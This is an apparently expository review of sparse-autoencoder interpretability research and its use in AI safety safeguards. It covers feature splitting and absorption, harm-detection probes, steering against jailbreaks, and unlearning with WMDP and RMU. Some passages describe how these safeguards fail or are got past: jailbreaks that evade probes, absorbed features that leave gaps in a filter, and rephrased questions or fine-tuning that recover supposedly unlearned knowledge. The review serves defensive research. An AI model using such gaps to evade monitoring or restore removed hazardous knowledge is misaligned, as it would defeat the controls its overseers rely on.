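Stitching means adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the error again. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. Cosine similarity between feature directions roughly predicted which would happen, so for GPT-2 a feature was classed as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

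By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were missing from the dictionary half its size. One of the missing features responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text where that feature was active. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, not just less detailed. This doesn't show that its concepts are arbitrary. A pocket English dictionary leaves out most words, but the words it contains mean the same as in a larger one.

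### Blue squares and Einstein

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which is the more serious problem for natural units. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with pictures that each show one of three shapes in one of three colors. Six features, three for shape and three for color, are enough to describe every picture, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

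The L1 penalty is lower with the nine compounds. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, the two separate features add 2 to the sum in the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$. The larger dictionary therefore gets a lower loss without containing any new information, and it no longer has a feature for "blue".

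Leask and colleagues looked for compounds in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions in a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on a model's activations. The meta-SAE expressed each direction as a combination of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The 2,304 entries closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

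I don't think this shows that "Einstein" is only a compound. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, and some of the rest may be specific to each feature. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so a model needs something more to tell the two apart. Park and colleagues found the same kind of structure in harm vectors. After they removed the part common to all harm, some categories still affected the model's judgements.

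Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to reveal one correct set of units, and that researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### Why training breaks up hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces splitting to the training objective itself. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for "dog" and another for "labrador", which is active only when "dog" is. Let $z_\ell$ be the strength of "labrador", $\bar z_\ell$ its average, and $\theta$ the angle between the two directions. For this pair to survive at the lowest loss, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

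$$\frac{z_\ell-\bar z_\ell}{\bar z_\ell}$$

takes on text where "dog" is inactive. But "labrador" is inactive on all of that text, so the fraction is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, which means that the two features point in the same direction and are really one feature. A strict hierarchy can't survive, whatever the model's own representation looks like.

Training can avoid this in two ways. It can drop "dog" and keep one feature for each breed, which is feature splitting. Or it can keep a "dog" feature that does not activate on labradors, which is feature absorption. Dorrell points out that absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "any dog without a feature of its own".

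There is also no size at which the splitting has to stop. If several features together reproduce an activation exactly, then

$$\|h-b\|=\Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|\le\sum_i z_i,$$

so one feature pointing straight from $b$ to $h$ never costs more than the combination and usually costs less. With enough features available, the best dictionary gives a separate feature to every direction in which the data lie, and in the extreme case to every data point. Such a dictionary would be a list of examples and not a set of concepts. Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit, since even the largest ones in the tests below have one feature for roughly every 700 texts.

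Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the condition in about 14 million pairs of features. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, so not every set of features would pass. The condition applies only to strict hierarchies, so a "labrador" feature that sometimes fires strongly without "dog" can pass. The proof covers the L1 penalty but not TopK.

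Given this result, safety researchers can't conclude that a model divides fraud into phishing, fake invoices and investment scams just because a fraud feature splits into features for those three. They also can't conclude that the model has no general concept of fraud if a dictionary has no general fraud feature.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their starting point

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and researchers can repeat it with a different random seed while keeping everything else the same. A feature that depends on the seed is hard to defend as a natural unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B had a close counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed. The share was 42% for a 32,768-feature dictionary on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Overlap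 fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries came closer to a natural set of features.

Many of the features without a counterpart were still easy to interpret, so even a feature that clearly responds to requests for malware, for example, might not appear in another run.

Features recur more consistently across runs in smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Few features were close to that average, because most appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

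The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while the stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable features did little damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided that region differently.

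Training settings strongly affect feature stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained 8,192-feature dictionaries on Pythia 70M from three seeds. With $k$ at 64, about 64% of features appeared in all three dictionaries. The share was about 56% with $k$ at 128 and 3% with $k$ at 256, partly because most features at $k$ = 256 were almost never active. Longer training generally made features more stable, so some of the disagreement between seeds may come from stopping training too early.

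### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that natural units exist. They start from a postulate about the model, not about the SAE. For every text $x$, the model's representation is

$$h(x)=A\,z(x),$$

where the $M$ columns of $A$ are fixed directions of length one, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present. No strength is negative and at most $K$ of them are above zero. Features must also be recoverable from the representation, which Peng and colleagues ensure by requiring some $\gamma>0$ such that

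$$\|Av\|\ge\gamma\,\|v\|\quad\text{whenever } v \text{ has at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

A model builds each representation from a few features from one large stock, and no two selections of features produce the same representation. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic.

Suppose that somebody proposes a rival dictionary of $m$ features that uses at most $k$ of them per text, satisfies the same recoverability condition and also reproduces every $h(x)$ exactly. They call the rival efficient if any of these holds:

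- $m=M$ and $k=K$
- $k<K$
- $m<M$ and $k<2K$

They prove that if the features are rich enough, any other efficient dictionary is just the atomic dictionary with its features reordered. No exact dictionary can describe every text with fewer than $K$ features, and a dictionary with fewer features in total than the atomic one must use at least $2K$ for some texts. Like the theorem on natural latents, this result establishes a strong form of uniqueness, but only under its assumptions.

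The most doubtful assumption is richness, which requires texts that combine every possible set of $K$ features, in widely varying strengths. With only 1,000 features and 10 per text, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ such sets. The blue-square example isn't rich, because no picture is both blue and red, so its nine compounds don't contradict the theorem. A strict hierarchy isn't rich either, because no text contains "labrador" without "dog". The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't cover strict hierarchies, which are the case that matters most for granularity.

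### Why broad features should come back

A real SAE is almost certainly smaller than the full stock of atoms, so Peng and colleagues also ask what an undersized dictionary contains. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is present, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest of these shares. Their recovery principle guarantees that a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ contains a close match for atom $i$ if

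$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_{(j)},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that are too rare to fit. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many atoms. Simulated SAEs recovered far more than the guaranteed number. The principle assumes that the researcher has set $k$ equal to the true $K$. Nobody knows the true $K$, but the simulations suggest that there is some room for error.

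A separate theorem covers a simple hierarchy in which each parent concept has two children, and exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has features that are active in nearly the same texts as the parent and each child, though the features' directions may differ from the true directions.

This explains how a broad feature could disappear and then return as dictionaries grow. If a dictionary has room for only one feature about pets, the best choice is a blend that is active for every pet. With room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single feature covers all pets. With room for three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own feature. Someone who compared only the first two dictionaries would conclude that "pet" had split permanently.

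Peng and colleagues found this pattern in features for the first letters of words. For each prefix, the table shows the share of words with that prefix that activated the feature closest to "starts with a".

| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The two smaller dictionaries allowed 32 active features at once ($k=32$), and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues raised $k$ to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few features at once. That fits the blue-square argument, since a tight limit on active features favors compound features, but it also means that dictionary size alone may not explain why the broad feature returned.

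### Tests on dictionaries of up to 131,072 features

For their main tests, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron 8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that a search engine can compare texts. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on vectors for about 90 million texts.

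If the theory is right, features should persist as dictionaries grow. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. Larger dictionaries also had about as many broad features as smaller ones, with a longer tail of narrow features, which is direct evidence that training can add narrow features without replacing the broad ones. By contrast, when the researchers sorted the same texts into more and more k-means clusters, the clusters became smaller.

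A feature should also reappear when a dictionary is trained on different data. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, and any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gave an overlap of at most 15% and usually close to zero.

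The last prediction is that large dictionaries contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues looked for features that matched known categories in three hierarchies: one- and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification from kingdom to genus. At every level, the average match was best in one of the two largest dictionaries.

The two models agreed much less with each other than dictionaries of different sizes from one model did. Their largest dictionaries shared about 11,000 features (8%) at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. Some of these shared features are quite specific, such as those for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Comparing two models is a better test of convergence than changing the size of one model's dictionary.

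### How far the two sides really disagree

Much of the evidence on each side is compatible with the other side's view. Leask and colleagues showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, as the recovery principle predicts. The two groups disagree about whether large dictionaries contain units or compounds, but they studied this under different conditions.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
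|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Gemini and Nemotron embedding models |
| One vector represents | A token in its context | A whole text |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 for GPT-2 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Features active at once | 35 to 44 on average | 32, rising to 128 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma | 0.7 |

The number of active features, $k$, may explain a lot. Leask and colleagues made their GPT-2 dictionaries 128 times larger while $k$ stayed near 40, so the limit continued to favor compound features. Peng and colleagues raised the limit as the dictionaries grew. Their theory predicts compounds like the "Einstein" ones when the limit is too strict. But raising $k$ doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the dictionaries that Lim and colleagues trained with the highest $k$ were by far the least stable.

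With a threshold of 0.7, a feature that had split into compounds could still count as persisting. For example, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ with "blue". The threshold is strict enough to exclude chance matches, because no pair of features passed it when Lim and colleagues rotated one of their dictionaries at random.

Comparing when features are active is a better check. If blue things are rare and a third of them are squares, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only about 0.58, assuming equal activation strengths. Peng and colleagues used this measure with the same threshold of 0.7 and found that 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted, so compounds can explain at most part of the original result.

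When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary from another random seed, 87.0% of its features had a match. For the 32,768-feature dictionary, only 54.5% did, while 48.5% had a match in both of the larger dictionaries. Changing this dictionary's seed thus loses nearly as many features as changing its size. The theory's explanation is that the dictionary cannot reliably recover rarer features. Still, about half of a large dictionary's features may be specific to one training run.

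I find the evidence for a stable core of common features convincing, at least in embedding models. It is still unclear whether this extends to chat models, whose internal activations safety researchers usually work with. Peng and colleagues leave tests on a language model's internal activations to future work.

### Many levels at once

Even if atomic features exist, they don't single out one level of detail. The largest Gemini dictionary has features for food, potatoes and hash browns, and others for music, jazz and John Coltrane. Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 pairs in it of a broader "parent" feature and a narrower "child" feature. These hierarchies are looser than the ones Dorrell ruled out, because a parent only had to be active in roughly 70% or more of the texts that activated the child. Absorption could explain some of the texts that activated the child but not the parent.

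A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask which combinations of features are active on exactly that set. Phishing, for instance, might be represented by "fraud" and "email" both being active. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs, so its size doesn't fix the granularity of every concept a researcher can read from it. But with the standard ReLU encoder, no combination of features can isolate a narrow concept if other examples of the broader concept it belongs to lie among the narrow concept's examples.

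So the atomic theory might only partly satisfy the uniqueness test. There might be one correct set of concepts, but it would include broad and narrow ones, and a developer would still have to choose among them. The theory could be more useful for rejecting categories. If no feature or simple combination of features matched AILuminate's "nonviolent crimes", which groups arson with hacking, that would suggest that the category exists for its authors' convenience.

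Neither side tested harmful concepts. The known hierarchies in the tests were letters, places and species, which have agreed boundaries and plenty of examples, while harmful concepts often have neither. The recovery principle also implies that rare concepts appear last, and a concept such as making a virus more transmissible is rare in ordinary text. Researchers could make it more common by training the SAE on virology papers, but then the level of detail at which harm appears would depend on their choice of texts as well as on dictionary size.

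## What split features do to detection and steering

A single feature in a feature dictionary often doesn't cover everything its label suggests, and the gaps tend to grow as the dictionary gets larger. The simplest safeguard built from such a dictionary uses one feature that fires on harmful requests, and either blocks whatever activates it or steers the model along its direction. This works only if that feature has no such gaps.

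### A feature with a hole in it

Feature absorption is hard to notice because the broad feature still seems to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrates this with the first letters of words, where the correct answer is clear. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe can read its first letter from the same activation.

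The missing letter turns up elsewhere:

1. Feature 1085 fires on "short", with or without capitals.
2. Its direction contains a little of "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's.
3. It fires about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.
4. Removing feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues took the S component out of its direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

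As with the blue squares, training favors this arrangement because it uses one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in artificial data with four known features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it learned a version of the broader feature that switched off whenever the narrower one was present.

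A clean split does less damage than absorption. Another dictionary had one feature for words that start with a capital L and one for words that start with a small l, and anyone who wants both can use both. Absorption leaves gaps in what a feature detects, and these are hard to predict. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested. It was worse in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. None of the dictionaries matched the linear probe at identifying first letters.

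Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned absorption into a benchmark score that also counts partial cases, where the main feature fires weakly and others make up the difference. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, $S$ the main features for a letter and $A$ the features that absorb it. For a word that shows absorption, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A}z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{i\in A}z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{i\in S}z_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}.$$

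For "short", the main feature contributes nothing, so the score is 1. If the main and absorbing features contributed equally, the score would be 0.5. The benchmark averages these scores over all words whose first letter the probe gets right, counting words without absorption as 0.

Nobody seems to have measured absorption in a feature for harm, but it could happen to a "harmful request" feature if the dictionary also has one for requests to write malware. Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful requests ask for malware and that the narrow feature absorbs them all. A filter based on the broad feature can then catch at most 80. Lowering its threshold wouldn't help, because the feature's strength on those 20 requests is zero, the same as on harmless requests. Adding the malware feature to the filter would restore the coverage, but it would also increase over-blocking if that feature fires on questions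 from security researchers. Steering by removing only the broad feature would likewise leave the malware feature in place.

### Several levels in one dictionary

One remedy is to train the dictionary so that its broad features have to work without the narrow ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. They put the features in a fixed order, choose a set $\mathcal M$ of sizes, and require the first $m$ features to approximate the activation on their own for every size $m$ in the set. The main part of the loss is

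$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\|h-b-\sum_{i\le m}z_i\,d_i\Big\|^2.$$

Their example comes from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, so the feature for female words no longer fired on it. In a nested dictionary, the early features must also work without the later ones. If the "Lily" feature comes late in the order, the early features' approximation gets worse unless the feature for female words fires on "Lily" too.

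On Gemma 2 2B, the nested dictionaries had much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly larger approximation errors. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs and found that absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, but only slightly in the nested one. They also tested whether removing a few features could stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender. This worked less well as the dictionary grew for most designs, but generally better for the nested design. The nested design lost this advantage on Pythia 160M, possibly because a model that small represents such concepts poorly.

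A nested dictionary lets a developer choose between broad and narrow features without training a separate dictionary for each level. But the researcher sets the sizes of the nested levels, or the distribution from which training draws them, so the levels aren't a discovery about the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run.

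### Features that fire unreliably

Absorption is one cause of low feature sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to its activating examples. Researchers can't tell from those examples alone which similar texts the feature misses.

To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collect 15 texts that activate a feature and have GPT-4.1 mini write ten more like them. The model gets only the examples, so a badly worded label can't affect the result. The score is the share of new texts that activate the feature.

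One test covered 1,347 features that an automated check had rated highly interpretable, from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts that a language model wrote to imitate their real examples, and 23 (1.7%) fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain the failures. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual activating examples.

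Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven designs from the SAEBench collection, including the nested one. These averages cover only fairly common features that still fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which excludes 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Many narrow harmful concepts are probably too rare to be included.

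A feature can also have high sensitivity and low coverage. If the malware feature had absorbed every request for malware, the 15 examples for "harmful request" would include no malware requests, and nothing would prompt the language model to write any. The feature could score 100% on sensitivity and still miss a fifth of harmful requests. A developer needs labelled harmful requests to find the missing ones, and could use those labelled requests to train a linear probe instead.

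### Many features against a plain probe

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes such a probe as the baseline for monitoring a model's activations. A classifier that combines many dictionary features should at least match the probe, because one feature can detect cases that another misses.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They then added these probes to a set of five standard methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. The feature-based probes were chosen on 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance on new data. They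 also didn't help when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

On eight tasks where Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language or style of the test examples, the plain probe usually did better than the probe that used features. This counts against one argument for using features, that a probe with only a few readable inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data and so should hold up better on unfamiliar text.

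In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test for harmful intent. They trained probes to detect it and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. The plain linear probes were almost perfect, and the feature-based ones did worse.

Anthropic's researchers had somewhat better results with prompts about biological weapons. In Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, they report that classifiers based on features can be competitive with classifiers based on raw activations. But they call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most, since features add a lot of complexity. Anthropic later tested linear probes on the model's activations as a cheaper safeguard, using training data generated from a written constitution. The production system described earlier also begins with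 a probe.

A classifier that combines many features can also fail when a request is presented differently. Mei and Ma studied 27 dictionaries for eight models in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Adding irrelevant context or changing the format of a prompt had a much larger effect on which features fired than small edits to wording or punctuation. They also trained linear classifiers on the features to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they picked up to 20 features that consistently changed in the same direction across its new versions. These features accounted for 43% of the total size of the feature contributions to changes in the classifier's output in Gemma and 56% in Llama.

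Mei and Ma used those changes to predict which correctly classified prompts would fail in at least two of ten further versions. Ranking prompts by the classifier's original margin alone put one that would fail above one that wouldn't 86% of the time in Gemma and 90% in Llama. Adding the feature changes raised this to 94% and 96%. A dictionary might therefore help a developer find where a detector is likely to fail, even if it doesn't make a better detector.

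The choice of examples sets the level of detail for a plain probe, as it does for an averaged direction. How finely harm is divided then depends on the people who choose and label those examples rather than on the dictionary.

### Whether dictionary size matters for safety

Apparently nobody has compared dictionary sizes on a harm-detection task at a fixed rate of false positives. The rate has to be fixed because a detector can always catch more harm by flagging more text.

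The closest evidence on detection in general comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that dictionary size mattered relatively little for probes that combine features from Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. They measured the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. This measure averages over every possible threshold, so the results could differ for a deployed safeguard, which uses a single threshold, often one with a very low false positive rate.

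The closest result on a safety task comes from *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which varied the number of concepts in a dictionary that protects robot-control models from harmful instructions. The paper built each concept from a set of example stimuli, so its dictionary isn't a sparse autoencoder.

| Concepts in the dictionary | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
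|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.8% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 60.9% |
| 128 | 6.0% | 59.2% |
| 256 | 5.7% | 58.3% |

Attacks and legitimate tasks both succeeded less often as the dictionary grew. The larger dictionaries may have made harm easier to detect, or they may just have triggered more interventions. Beyond 128 concepts, the differences were about the size of the margins of error.

### Steering with groups of features

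Dictionaries look more useful for steering. The usual method scores each feature by how differently it behaves on examples of wanted and unwanted output, then steers with the highest-scoring features. If a concept has split, some of its pieces may score too low to be selected. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ran 32 trials on each task, keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with features chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixtures worked better than the original top 100.

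The method works down the ranking and, for each feature it selects, adds the features that point in the most similar directions, giving less weight to those that are less similar. The table gives success rates for making a model's output less toxic.

| Steering method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Difference of average activations | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Direction of a linear probe | 71.4% | 63.5% |
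| Features that differ most in average strength | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| The same, with neighbors | 85.3% | 73.8% |
| Features most informative about the behavior | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| The same, with neighbors | 77.8% | 75.5% |

Adding neighboring features improved the average in all 24 comparisons across two models, three tasks and four ways of scoring features, but usually by only one or two points. On toxicity, selecting features at all made a larger difference than adding neighbors. That advantage depends on the task. When Gemma had to choose between conflicting sources of knowledge, the plain difference of averages scored 60.3%, slightly above every feature-based method.

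Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested a safety use more directly and measured its effect on ordinary performance. They compared a model's features on the words of a harmful request with its features on the same words inside a jailbreak. They kept the features that shifted consistently, then steered the model to undo the shift. Across four models, this gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than steering with a difference of averages, particularly against jailbreaks absent from the training examples. The method often used tens or hundreds of features, so looking for a single "jailbreak" feature would probably have worked much less well.

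Once the features are chosen, their method is equivalent to adding one vector to the model's activations. A developer could therefore use the dictionary to choose the vector and then deploy the model without the dictionary. Features help more with steering than with detection, perhaps because a steering vector changes everything that lies along it, so leaving out irrelevant features helps somewhat. A detector can use any difference between harmful and harmless text without affecting the model.

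### Side effects

Steering with a single feature can still disturb others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured this for 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the activations on many different texts. The study's stability score (at most 1) measures how consistently the model's output shifts in the same direction. Its collateral score is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

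Duan then tried to predict both from facts available before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbors' and how often it fires alongside other features. The table compares features that had good predictions on new texts with those that had bad ones. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant before correcting for multiple tests.

| Model | Stability, good / bad | Collateral, good / bad |
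|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 / 0.54* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 / 0.80* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28* |

Side effects are therefore partly predictable, but screening improved both measures only in GPT-2. In Llama, it reduced collateral by about a quarter but barely improved stability. Even the features with good predictions had a stability score of only 0.22 in Llama, so the same push changed the output quite differently from one text to another.

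In GPT-2, the best single predictor of side effects was how crowded a feature's neighborhood was. That would be consistent with splitting, which produces features with similar directions, but other predictors did best in the other models. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary of about 32,000 features with one four times as large, side effects were still predictable, though somewhat less so, and screening became less reliable.

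These experiments used encyclopedia text and a general sample of features, so they don't show how much steering against harm would disturb legitimate answers. Duan cites O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who found that steering with features made a model safer but weakened unrelated abilities. The collateral count mixes that kind of damage with intended effects, because it includes any later features that should change when the steering works.

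## How wide a body of knowledge should unlearning remove

Classifiers and steering leave a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who gets past them can still use it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge. A developer can't give the training process a definition such as "knowledge that helps people make weapons", so the developer has to supply example texts, and the model loses whatever the training generalizes to from them. Twenty papers on influenza transmission could represent only their own contents, influenza research in general, or all of virology, and nothing in the papers determines which.

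### How WMDP chose what to remove

Li and colleagues chose the WMDP questions to stand in for more dangerous knowledge that is closely related. Some cover precursors, such as published research on enhancing pathogens, which overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to design a new virus. In chemistry, where questions on one topic can range from harmless to very dangerous, the experts picked questions just less dangerous than the sensitive ones. For cyberweapons, which combine several components, they asked about the components with mainly offensive uses.

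They also checked whether this stand-in worked, using 122 biology questions they had left out of the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the effect extended beyond the published questions. The test is a little too easy, because the forget set consisted of the papers behind the biology questions, and some of the 122 may have drawn on the same papers.

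Where CUT pushed the model towards a novice's state, its successor RMU pushes it towards a random point:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector, and everything else is the same as in CUT. The left-hand term now scrambles the model's state on text from the forget set. CUT also used keywords to describe the target, but RMU uses only the two sets of texts.

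CUT damaged knowledge of computer security but not college computer science, just as it had damaged introductory virology but not college biology. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary virology and security texts that could be used to preserve this knowledge, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia articles as the retain set, because texts too similar to the forget set could reteach what the training was removing. They didn't try to remove chemistry, since they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the lost abilities.

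### Forgetting one way of asking

A forget set can also be too narrow in form. For each of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues wrote a direct question, a reverse question that gave the answer and asked for the event, and an indirect question that didn't name the shuttle. After RMU, a small Llama model revealed 8% of the facts in answer to direct questions and 96% in answer to reverse questions. It revealed every fact under at least one wording.

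RMU also left other knowledge almost intact, as accuracy on facts the model should have kept fell only from 51.1% to 49.8%. This is weak evidence of precision, because RMU removed little of the target knowledge either. The other methods generally removed knowledge more thoroughly when their training questions covered the target and its surroundings in finer detail, but RMU didn't.

This was one historical event and one small model, but it is a reason to be careful with WMDP's results, which rest mainly on multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues also tested CUT with linear probes, which recovered little of the missing knowledge, and with an automated attack. The attack broke the original model in under 50 steps but failed on the CUT-treated model after 2,500, though they tried it on only one question from each of two subjects. *ConceptGuard* reports that Łucki and colleagues (2025) later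 reversed most of RMU's effect by fine-tuning the model or removing certain directions from its activations.

### How far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spread beyond the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After each unlearning run, they tested the model on the forget set, on other passages from the same area, and on passages from the other nine areas.

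They mainly measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They also wrote multiple-choice questions for one combination of model and method. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly.

| Passages tested | Perplexity, compared with before | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times as high | 61.4% | 52.1% |
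| Same subject area | 3.49 times as high | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subject areas | 2.31 times as high | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell almost a third as much as accuracy on the target, and nearly as much as accuracy in the target's own subject area, so the damage spread beyond that area. Gradient ascent is an unusually crude method because it has no retain set. Two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65%, but average damage still declined in the same order.

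Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. For a forget set $f$ and another set of passages $e$, they predicted

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before on } e)}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before on } f)}.$$

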